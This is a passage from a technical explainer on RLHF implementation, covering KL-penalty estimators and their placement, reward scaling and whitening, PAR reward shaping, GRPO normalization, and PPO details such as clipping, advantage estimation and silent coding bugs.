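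PPO code usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. The two choices update the policy differently, even though their objectives look the same when written out.

The gradient of the true divergence is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

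When the penalty is part of the reward, the code treats the estimate as a constant and uses it to weight the gradient of the answer's log-probability. With $k_1$, this reproduces the formula exactly. When the penalty is part of the loss, the code differentiates the estimate itself. The resulting gradient includes how the estimate changes for the tokens already sampled, but not how changing the policy would affect which tokens get sampled.

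Suppose the policy in the two-token example has a single parameter, the log-odds of token A. The correct gradient of the divergence is 0.275, so gradient descent would make A less likely.

| Estimator | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.275 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| $k_3$ | 0.025 | 0.250 |

The $k_1$ estimator works in the reward but has no average effect in the loss. A run that uses it in the loss will still have a β in its settings file and a penalty in its logs, but nothing will pull the policy back toward the reference model. $k_2$ has the correct gradient in the loss, even though it is the only one of the estimators that is biased. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty in methods such as GRPO may have been chosen for how accurately it estimates the divergence, although its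 gradient is what matters in a loss.

The popular choice, $k_3$ in the loss, gives nearly the correct gradient in this example, but its gradient is actually that of the forward KL, the divergence of the reference policy from the policy. The two gradients differ widely when the policy often produces tokens that the reference policy almost never produces. If the reference probability of token A were 0.01 instead of 0.25, the correct gradient would be 1.15, while $k_3$ in the loss would give 0.49. Using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient. In the original example, the reward term contributes 0.025 and the loss term 0.250, for a total of 0.275.

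A token-by-token loss ignores how the choice of one token affects the penalty on later ones, so even with $k_2$ in the loss, the gradient is exactly correct only for single-token answers.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these configurations on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO, values of β from 0.05 to 1, and a reward that checked the final answer:

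- $k_1$ in the reward trained stably.
- $k_1$ in the loss caused instability at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. A term that averages zero still adds noise, which may be the reason.
- $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β.
- $k_3$ in the loss trained stably despite its incorrect gradient.

The comparison between the two stable configurations is the most useful part for current practice. At β = 0.05, Qwen with $k_1$ in the reward scored 6 percent higher on mathematics, in relative terms, than Qwen with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more on mathematics (16 percent) than on the science questions (4 percent). Putting $k_1$ in the reward gave higher scores for both models on both sets of questions, but because the larger gain was on science for Qwen and on mathematics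 for Llama, it is hard to claim that the correct gradient mainly helps models generalize. The rewards came from an answer checker, so the size of the gains may not carry over to a learned reward model, although the mathematics of the gradients does.

These results assume that the policy trains on answers it has just generated. To save time, large training systems often generate answers with a slightly older copy of the policy, and then none of the four configurations has the correct gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that different versions of the penalty need in this setting. For a token-level penalty, the correction is to multiply each token's estimate by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy. Over a whole answer, the product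 of these ratios is very noisy, and Shah and colleagues report that practical code uses cruder weights or none.

Libraries' conventions for the KL penalty depend on the algorithm. The code that Çağatan and Akgün used, from the open-source TRL library, puts the penalty in the reward, as does Huang and colleagues' reproduction. Popular GRPO implementations put the $k_3$ estimator in the loss. Switching from PPO to GRPO can therefore change both the estimator and the placement, even if β stays the same. A usable report needs to name the algorithm, the estimator and the placement as well as β.

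### Dropping the penalty

The usual argument for setting β to zero is that the reward is hard to exploit when a program can check the answers. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computing time that the reference model uses, and Shah and colleagues cite 2025 work arguing that the penalty limits exploration.

The closed-form optimum shows when the penalty would limit accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the reference policy solves a problem 30 percent of the time, the best policy solves it only 54 percent of the time at β = 1, 92 percent at β = 0.3, and above 99.9 percent at β = 0.1. Hard problems need a smaller β. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy solves it only 69 percent of the time at β = 0.1, but nearly 100 percent at β = 0.05. This fits Shah and colleagues' observation that both stable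 configurations did better with lower values of β.

Even with checkable answers, though, the penalty can help keep training stable. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle with answers from copies of the policy that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. When training was unstable without a penalty, a β of only 0.005 stabilized it, with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. They add that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. So the case for β = 0 is strongest when the reward is hard to cheat and the training data is fresh.

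With a learned reward model, the divergence says something about how much damage the model's errors can do. Let $h(x,y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on an answer. For any positive λ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[h(x,y)]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{\lambda h(x,y)}\right].$$

The second term in the brackets depends only on the reference policy, so it stays constant during training, and the bound on the policy's average error rises with the divergence. But the constant is unknown, and rare but enormous reward model errors can make it so large that the bound is useless.

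Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use this inequality in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and provide evidence on training without the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on dialogue prompts against a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger one, which served as the gold reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7 percent of comparisons. The training code recorded the divergence but did not penalize it.

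Averaged over five seeds, unpenalized PPO's gold reward peaked at 1.20 points above the starting policy, at a divergence of 27 nats. Unpenalized GRPO's peaked at 1.27 points above, at 39 nats. At those peaks the proxy reward had risen by 2.35 and 2.80 points, about twice as much, so it overstated the improvement even at the best checkpoints. Gold reward fell with further optimization, which therefore has to be limited somehow. The experiment doesn't show that a penalty would do this better than ending the run at the right moment, because it has no penalized PPO or GRPO run.

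Wang and colleagues object that keeping a policy close to its starting point can also suppress valuable improvements. They instead change the reward by adding a bonus for sampled answers that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The bonus hedges against errors in the reward model's ranking and grows with the measured divergence. This method reached a gold reward of 1.43 at 32 nats, the best result of the nine methods they compared. The gold reward was still a model's score, and the policy was tiny by current standards, but the result is reasonable evidence that adjusting β isn't the only way to respond to a growing divergence.

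For a learned reward, a positive β remains the safer starting point. A team that sets β to zero should still measure the KL divergence and check quality separately.

### Replacing the reference policy with an entropy bonus

Another way to save the cost of a reference model is to reward the policy for staying varied. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different answers. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained with RLOO and added this bonus to the reward model's score for each answer:

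$$\beta\cdot\frac{-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Without that division, the policy could collect a larger bonus just by writing more.

At a learning rate of one millionth, models of all three sizes quickly overoptimized, however large the bonus was. Runs with an ordinary KL penalty of β = 0.05 stayed stable at the same rate. At a tenth of that rate, the 1B model trained well and beat its supervised starting point, but it did equally well with no bonus. The 2.8B model overoptimized at all six bonus sizes, even at a twentieth of the original learning rate. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent this.

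Their explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference policy, which discourages further drift. The entropy bonus does not depend on the reference policy. It rewards any answer to which the policy itself gives a low probability, including nonsense. In their runs, the bonus tended to rise as overoptimization set in and to shrink when training was stable.

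To test this, they reversed the sign, so the policy lost reward for being varied. The 1B model then trained stably at the higher learning rate with a coefficient of 0.05 or 0.1. The 2.8B model still failed to improve reliably at any setting. The entropy bonus seems to have contributed to the smaller model's failures, but removing it is not a general fix.

The comparison used only one seed per configuration, and the 2.8B model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one, an odd pattern that chance could partly explain. The entropy bonus was also weaker than the KL penalty. Because the bonus is divided by length, the largest coefficient tried, 0.5, amounts to 0.0125 reward points per nat for a 40-token summary, a quarter of the strength used in the KL runs. The experiments therefore show that an entropy bonus of this size is no substitute for a reference policy. There is good reason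 to doubt that a larger bonus would be, since it wouldn't anchor the policy to a reference either.

They also caution against carrying a divergence limit from one model to another. The 2.8B model had severely overoptimized at divergences that the 1B and 6.9B models reached without immediate collapse. A limit that was safe for one policy and reward model therefore has to be rechecked for another.

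## Putting reward scores on a scale

The strength of a given β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, and there are several ways to set that scale.

### Why the scale is arbitrary

The earlier example added 100 to every score, but the added constant can also differ between prompts, because the reward model's loss only compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model could score all answers to cooking questions near 5 and all answers to legal questions near −5 and still get every comparison right.

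The loss does constrain the spread of the scores, but the result depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose it picks the preferred answer in a fraction $p$ of pairs, always with the same gap $d$ between the two scores. The average loss is

$$L(d)=p\log(1+e^{-d})+(1-p)\log(1+e^{d}),$$

which is smallest at $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best gap is 0.53 points at 63 percent accuracy, 0.80 at 69 percent and 2.9 at 95 percent. On pairs that the model has memorized, $p$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. Model size, learning rate and the number of epochs can therefore all change the spread.

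### Setting the zero and the spread

Ziegler and colleagues fixed both with two numbers, a gain $g$ and a bias $b$, which turn a raw score $r$ into $gr+b$. Their code samples answers from the reference policy, scores them with a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, and measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. It then sets

$$g=\frac{1}{\sigma},\qquad b=-\frac{\mu}{\sigma},$$

so the reference policy's answers have mean 0 and variance 1. If μ is 2 and σ is 1.6, the gain is 0.625 and the bias is −1.25, and a raw score of 3.6 becomes 1. The code does this both before and after it trains the reward model. In the online experiments, the team retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time with a new random output layer. Without normalization, each retraining could have changed the strength of the penalty.

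Stiennon and colleagues set only the zero point of the reward scale. Huang and colleagues copied this step by scoring every human summary in the fine-tuning data and using the average to set the bias of the reward model's last layer. *Direct Preference Optimization*, the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, describes earlier work as making rewards average zero "for all x", meaning for every prompt. A single bias can't do that because it shifts every prompt's scores by the same amount.

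The zero point has no effect on the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, but it matters wherever the code compares scores with a fixed number, such as the −1 given to an unfinished answer. The 6.9B reward model gave −3.42 to the supervised model's summary of the relationship post, so an unfinished answer would have scored higher than that complete summary.

Other methods update the scale during training. Some code keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the scores. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a version that recomputes both from each batch. It also explains that subtracting a baseline does not change how the answers rank but can change the variance of the gradients.

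When the scale changes, so does the effective strength of the divergence penalty. Dividing the scores by a standard deviation $s$ and then applying a penalty of β per nat is equivalent to applying a penalty of $\beta s$ per nat to the original scores. With β = 0.05, the effective penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.025 per nat if $s$ falls from 2 to 0.5. This could happen when a policy's answers become more alike, which is when a weaker penalty is least desirable.

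Clipping limits the effect of extreme scores. The highest validation score from Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward models averaged 11.75, about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. Clipping at one standard deviation would reduce that score to 6.7, but the policy would get no extra reward for improving answers that already score above 6.7.

### One β with three reward models

Because Huang and colleagues set only the zero point of the reward scores, their three model sizes had different effective KL coefficients. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores on validation data, and the ± figures show how much each varied across four seeds.

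| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 4.78 ± 1.55 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.657 ± 0.086 | 1.361 ± 0.206 | 1.912 ± 0.078 |
| Effective KL coefficient at β = 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| β needed for an effective coefficient of 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.057 |

The means are so far from zero that the team probably measured them before shifting the scores. They also vary a lot between seeds, as expected for a quantity that the loss doesn't constrain. The spread is more stable, but for the 2.8B model, a seed with a spread one standard deviation below average would have an effective coefficient of 0.043, and a seed one standard deviation above would have 0.032. That variation is about as large as the difference between model sizes, so comparing sizes at a fixed β also compares slightly different penalties.

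The effective coefficient has its own weakness, because a standard deviation taken over a whole dataset includes differences between prompts. These differences are partly arbitrary, and the policy can't exploit them because it can't choose its prompts. If they accounted for half of the variance in the 6.9B model's scores, the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt would be 1.35 instead of 1.91, and the effective coefficient would be 0.037 instead of 0.026. It would be better to sample several reference-policy answers to each prompt and report the typical spread within a prompt.

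### When the scale has little effect

When β is zero, there is no KL penalty to weigh against the reward, and the Adam optimizer cancels most of the remaining effect of the reward's scale. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Doubling every reward doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the step stays the same. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they rescaled their reward models' scores after the experiments instead of before. They judged that the timing probably made no difference to the reinforcement learning runs, nearly all of which had no KL penalty.

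The cancellation isn't perfect. Adam adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and Huang and colleagues set it to 0.00001. This constant shrinks the step by 1 percent when the gradient is a steady 0.001, and by half when the gradient is 100 times smaller. Their code also limits changes in the value model's predictions to 0.2 points per round, which is a tighter limit when the scores are more spread out.

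With a positive β, Adam can't undo a change of scale, because it receives only the combined gradient of the reward and the penalty. The order of operations then becomes important. If $k$ is the estimated divergence and $s$ is the standard deviation used for scaling, the two orders give

$$\text{normalize first: } \frac{r}{s}-\beta k \qquad\qquad \text{penalize first: } \frac{r-\beta k}{s}.$$

Normalizing rewards before applying the divergence penalty changes the trade-off between reward and divergence and makes β comparable between reward models. Normalizing after the penalty divides both terms by the same number, so the trade-off doesn't change. If a paper reports only that it "normalized rewards," readers can't tell which order it used.

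### Reward whitening and answer length

OpenAI's 2019 code normalized the reward model's scores, subtracted the KL penalty at each token, and then whitened the resulting token rewards in each minibatch. Huang and colleagues showed in their 2023 write-up that the whitening function subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then adds the mean back.

In the 2024 reproduction, whitening led to shorter summaries that won fewer comparisons. But when Huang and colleagues compared outputs of similar length relative to the human-written summaries, models trained with and without whitening performed about equally well. The lower win rate therefore seems to reflect length more than quality, especially since the judge tended to favour longer summaries from all the PPO models.

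Huang and colleagues did not explain why whitening shortens answers. The arithmetic suggests a reason, although the derivation that follows is not from their paper. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards in a minibatch. A token with reward $x$ ends up with

$$\frac{x-m}{s}+m=\frac{x}{s}+m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The last term is the same for every token. It is negative when $m$ is positive and $s$ is below 1, so every additional token lowers the reward.

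Suppose every answer has 53 tokens and a score of 4.5 on the last token, ignoring the KL penalty. The mean reward per token is 4.5/53 = 0.085, and the standard deviation is 0.612. Whitening therefore shifts each token's reward by 0.085 × (1 − 1/0.612), or about −0.054. It also divides the rewards by the standard deviation, which scales the final score from 4.5 to 7.35, so a penalty of 0.054 equals about 0.033 points on the reward model's original scale. Finishing ten tokens earlier avoids a penalty of about a third of a point.

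Adding the mean back reduces this constant penalty but doesn't remove it. If the code didn't add it back, each token would receive an extra −0.139. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean would avoid the penalty.

The sign of the constant depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If the final score were −3.42, as for the supervised summary above, each token would gain 0.074 and whitening would favour longer answers. A policy whose scores start below zero and rise above it could therefore get a bonus for length early in training and a penalty later.

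Padding also changes the result. The function that Huang and colleagues printed has no mask, so it counts every position in the array it receives. Suppose that every answer has 30 tokens, a final score of 4.5 and 23 positions of padding with zero reward:

| Treatment of padding | Added to each token | Cost of ten more tokens, in original reward points |
|---|---|---|
| Counts towards the mean and standard deviation, then reset to zero | −0.054 | 0.33 |
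| Left out of the calculation | −0.036 | 0.29 |
| Counts, and keeps the added constant when the code sums later rewards | −0.054 | 0 |

In the last case, every answer receives the same constant 53 times, whatever its length, so stopping early does not change the total. This may be why whitening caused no obvious trouble in OpenAI's original style tasks, where the code always sampled 24 tokens. When checking a codebase, it helps to look at how it treats padded positions both before and after whitening.

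The derivation predicts the direction of the effect Huang and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove the cause, because whitening also changes the size of the rewards the value model has to predict. A run that only divides by the standard deviation would separate the two explanations.

### Bounding the reward

All the fixed scales described so far are linear, so an answer that scores twice as far above the mean earns twice the bonus. Reward shaping, in the sense used in recent RLHF work, changes the form of the reward as well. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

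$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{i})\big),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function from the reward model's loss and the $y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{i}$ are $M$ answers from the reference policy to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's own estimate of how often people would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. Subtracting the reference score also cancels any constant that belongs to the prompt. One reference answer worked about as well as ten, but a sigmoid without the subtraction did much worse.

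They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on a public preference dataset and compared several ways of transforming the same reward. The win rates below are length-controlled and come from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 judging each model against the supervised model.

| Transformation | Win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 899 |
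| None | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 |
| Clipping to one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 |

Standardizing the scores did not prevent overoptimization, and the answers became even longer than with no transformation. Clipping did not prevent it either, although it limits the reward. If the clipping range follows the running mean, as the standardization does, the upper limit rises with the scores, and the policy can keep raising its scores toward it.

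The training details list one KL coefficient, 0.005, for all these methods, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. Min-max rescaling divides the scores by their full range, which shrinks them far more than dividing by their standard deviation. For scores like those of Huang and colleagues' 6.9B model, which ran from about −3 to 12, the same β would be nearly eight times as strong under min-max rescaling as under standardization. PAR has a similar effect. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at zero and 0.045 at three points above the reference, so the KL penalty per nat, measured in original reward points, rises from 0.02 to 0.11 as the answers improve. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 on the untransformed reward, the proxy reward fell and the win rate rose. Some of the advantage of the bounded rewards may therefore come from a stronger penalty, and testing this would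 require tuning β separately for each method.

Better evidence supports the claim that very high scores are unreliable. The reward model's estimated preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, or a score 1.4 points above the reference answer's, and the relationship weakened beyond that. In a second epoch, the win rate declined under min-max rescaling but stayed fairly high under PAR. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer during training.

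The PAR paper also proves that the variance of the returns the value model has to predict is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount factor. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.999, that limit is one million, even though the reward is between 0 and 1. The experiments, in which the value model's loss was steadier under PAR, are more convincing than the theorem.

Shaping can also add or remove parts of the reward. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes estimating which part of a learned reward comes from exploitable features and subtracting it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit. A sigmoid of the existing score carries less of this risk, because it keeps all answers to a prompt in the same order when there is one reference answer. It still changes the best policy under a KL penalty, because that policy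 depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

### Normalizing within a group of answers

GRPO standardizes the scores within each prompt's group of answers, which removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt and the overall scale. Multiplying all scores by a fixed gain and adding a fixed bias therefore has almost no effect. But standardizing also enlarges tiny differences. Four answers that score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same advantages as four that score 1, 2, 3 and 4, even if the reward model's errors are far larger than 0.01.

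The standard version divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation before applying the KL penalty in the loss, so the effective KL coefficient, measured in original score points, differs between prompts. At β = 0.05, the penalty for one nat of divergence is 0.10 original points on a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.005 where it is 0.1. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original scores, on prompts where the reward model gives the answers the most similar scores.

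A nonlinear transformation still matters under GRPO, but less. In the earlier example, answers scoring 1, 2, 3 and 6 had advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. With PAR and a reference score of 1, the advantages become −1.50, −0.24, 0.57 and 1.17. The highest-scoring answer still has the largest advantage, but by a smaller margin, and training discourages the lowest-scoring answer more strongly.

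Fu and colleagues' results fit this. They trained four models on a dialogue dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with the untransformed reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero, while PAR kept training stable. Under GRPO the differences were modest. Llama-3.1-8B overoptimized with or without PAR, but its win rate ended near 62 percent with it and 52 percent without. Qwen3-4B's win rate was 81 percent with PAR and 84 percent without. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps mainly by stabilizing the value model, which GRPO doesn't have.

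## Implementing PPO

PPO has a value model and a clipping rule that plain RLOO lacks, so more can go wrong. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert says the hardest bugs to find are silent coding mistakes, not errors in the mathematics. The run finishes and the reward may even rise, but the policy has learned from the wrong numbers. Researchers have known for years that PPO is sensitive to how it is implemented. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Engstrom and colleagues for the effect of implementation details on stability and for the practice of whitening advantages.

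### The clipped objective

PPO updates the policy several times on one batch of answers. After the first update the policy has changed, so the answers now come from a slightly older version, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The probability ratio measures how much the policy has changed on each token:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

PPO then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_t\big)\right],$$

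where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $c$ is the clip range, usually 0.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it and has 0.40 now, so its ratio is 1.33. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.33 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is −1, the terms are −1.33 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.33, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has already passed the clipping limit in the direction that matches the sign of its advantage.

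The ratio can move outside the clip range. The first update starts from a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect on the gradient, so one large step can push a token's ratio well past 1.2. All tokens also share the same weights, so an update for one token changes the ratios of others.

The limit is also relative, so a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before clipping stops it, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rare tokens therefore gain probability slowly, so some newer methods raise the upper limit.

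### Minibatches and repeated passes

The code can split a batch into minibatches and make one update on each, then shuffle the batch and go through it again. With one minibatch and one pass, the probability ratio is always 1, so the clip range in the settings file has no effect and PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient.

Huang and colleagues' 2024 reproduction makes four passes over each batch of 512 answers and treats the batch as a single minibatch, so it makes four updates per batch and about 7,800 in total. Lambert says two to six passes are typical and warns that beyond about six, the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the answers.

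Many codebases also divide a minibatch into micro-batches that fit in memory and add up their gradients before making one update. If a report gives only "a minibatch size of 64", readers can't tell whether each pass through a batch of 512 made eight updates, or one update from eight micro-batches of 64.

Batch size matters more in PPO than in supervised learning because gradients from sampled answers are very noisy. Lambert adds that PPO's clipping ties the batch size to the effective size of each step, so changing the learning rate does not fully compensate for a smaller batch. A team that halves the batch size to fit its hardware should report this, because it changes the algorithm.

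### Estimating and whitening advantages

The one-step advantage introduced earlier, $\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$, looks only one token ahead. Practical PPO code uses generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the later one-step values with shrinking weights:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At λ = 0 this is the one-step estimate, which has little noise but is biased by the value model's errors. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the rewards that followed minus the first prediction. This estimate is noisier but less biased.

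With the usual λ of 0.95, the score has practically no influence on how a long answer begins until the value model has learned to predict it. Suppose the value model is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere, and an answer scores 2 at its last token. That token gets an advantage of 2, the one before it gets 1.9, and the first token of a 30-token answer gets 0.45. The first token of a 500-token answer gets about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. This is tolerable for summaries of about 50 tokens, but a run with long answers that copies λ = 0.95 depends much more on the value model.

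Before the update, the code whitens the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Advantages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 become −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36. All three tokens turned out better than predicted, but PPO now pushes the probabilities of the first two down because their advantages were below the mean.

Advantage whitening makes the size of the policy update largely independent of the reward scale. Like any scaling applied after the KL penalty, it leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged. It also amplifies noise when all the advantages are small. Reward whitening is a separate, optional step that adds the mean back. If a report mentions only "whitening", readers can't tell which one the code used.

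TensorFlow and PyTorch compute the standard deviation differently by default. TensorFlow's function divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$, while PyTorch's divides by $n-1$. The results differ by 6 percent in Huang and colleagues' example with nine values, but the difference is negligible in a minibatch with thousands of tokens.

### The 2024 configuration

The table sets the PPO settings from the 2024 reproduction beside the ranges that Lambert describes as common but not universal.

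| Setting | Huang and colleagues (2024) | Lambert's typical range |
|---|---|---|
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discount factor | 1 | – |
| Minibatches per batch | 1 | – |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 2–6 |
| Batch size | 512 | 256–1,024 prompts |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.01–0.1 |
| Learning rate, in millionths | 3, with linear decay | 1–5 |
| Optimizer | AdamW, epsilon 0.00001 | – |
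| Limit on changes in value predictions | 0.2 | – |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.1 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Starting point of the value model | Reward model | Reward model, or supervised model with a random output layer |
| Dropout | Off | – |

Only the value loss coefficient falls outside Lambert's range, and the difference probably matters less than it seems to. In the reproduction, the value model is a separate network trained only on this loss, and the Adam optimizer cancels most of the effect of multiplying a gradient by a constant. When the policy and value model share a network, the coefficient determines how strongly the value loss affects the policy. Readers therefore need to know whether the two share parameters before copying the coefficient.

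### Silent errors and their symptoms

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If it stays on in PPO, two passes over the same text with the same weights give different probabilities. If the code records a log-probability of −1.20 for a token during sampling and computes −0.95 at the start of the update, the ratio is 1.28, and clipping can act on the token before the update has changed any weights. A ratio that differs from 1 at the start of the first update is a symptom of this problem. The KL penalty also becomes unreliable, since part of the measured divergence is noise. Huang and colleagues also turn dropout off during supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling, for consistency.

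As noted earlier, failing to divide the logits by the sampling temperature makes the KL divergence rise too fast. If two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, a policy sampling at a temperature of 0.7 picks the first token 81 percent of the time, but code that skips the division records a probability of 73 percent. If every token had the same positive advantage, updates computed with the correct probabilities would cancel on average, but the wrong probabilities make the updates keep raising the likelier token's probability. Whitened advantages average zero, which should weaken this drift but not remove it where the advantages vary. Sampling from only the most likely tokens creates a similar mismatch unless the trainer applies the same restriction. OpenAI's 2019 code avoided this by sampling from the whole vocabulary.

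A badly initialized value model produces noisy advantages, which make early training erratic. OpenAI's 2019 code set the weights of the value model's output layer to zero, so its first predictions were all 0. The 2024 reproduction initializes the value model from the reward model instead, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this improves the first gradients and reduces drift. But the reward model was trained to score only the EOS token, and its outputs elsewhere are nearly always negative. On one summary, they begin at −4.87 and reach 0.65 only at the EOS token. A value model initialized from these weights therefore starts with predictions that are far too low for most of the answer. Some teams address this by training the value model alone for a while before the first policy update.

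Wrong position indices make the probabilities depend on padding. Suppose a prompt has one real token and two padding tokens, followed by a three-token answer. OpenAI's code ignores the padding and numbers the answer's positions 1, 2 and 3. Code that counts the padding would number them 3, 4 and 5, and GPT-2 would compute different probabilities for the same text. The correction should be made only once, and Hugging Face's generation function already makes it. When Huang and colleagues also passed in their own position indices, generation collapsed.

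A good test is to run the same text with different padding and compare the outputs. Small numerical differences are normal. For the 6.9B reward model, moving the padding from one side to the other changed the average score by only about 0.0005.

Lambert lists several more errors of this kind:

| Error | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The policy loss includes prompt tokens | An inflated loss, with gradient spent on text the policy did not write |
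| The reward lands on the last padded position instead of the answer's last token | Scores that fail to improve, especially on short answers |
| The code uses stored log-probabilities as the current ones | A ratio stuck near 1 and no clipping |
| The policy or value loss covers padding | Losses that change when only the padding changes |
| Every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward | Invalid numbers from dividing zero by zero, unless the code adds a small constant |

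Logs help to find these errors, but general thresholds can mislead. Lambert suggests that a healthy run clips 5 to 30 percent of tokens and that 0 percent or more than 50 percent is a warning. Huang and colleagues measured the first two passes of OpenAI's original program and found that it clipped only 0.46 percent of tokens. With an optimizer that did not correctly match the original, the figure was 2 percent, which is closer to Lambert's healthy range.

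### Adam's epsilon in TensorFlow and PyTorch

That mismatch came from the Adam optimizer. Its running averages of each weight's gradient, $m_t$, and squared gradient, $v_t$, both start at zero, so Adam corrects them for being too small early in training. PyTorch and TensorFlow 1 put epsilon ($\epsilon$), the small constant in Adam's denominator, on different sides of that correction:

$$\text{PyTorch: } -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{1-b_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}$$

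$$\text{TensorFlow: } -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{1-b_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the update number, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages. Both versions come from the paper that introduced Adam. PyTorch uses the paper's main algorithm, and TensorFlow uses a rearranged formula given later in the paper.

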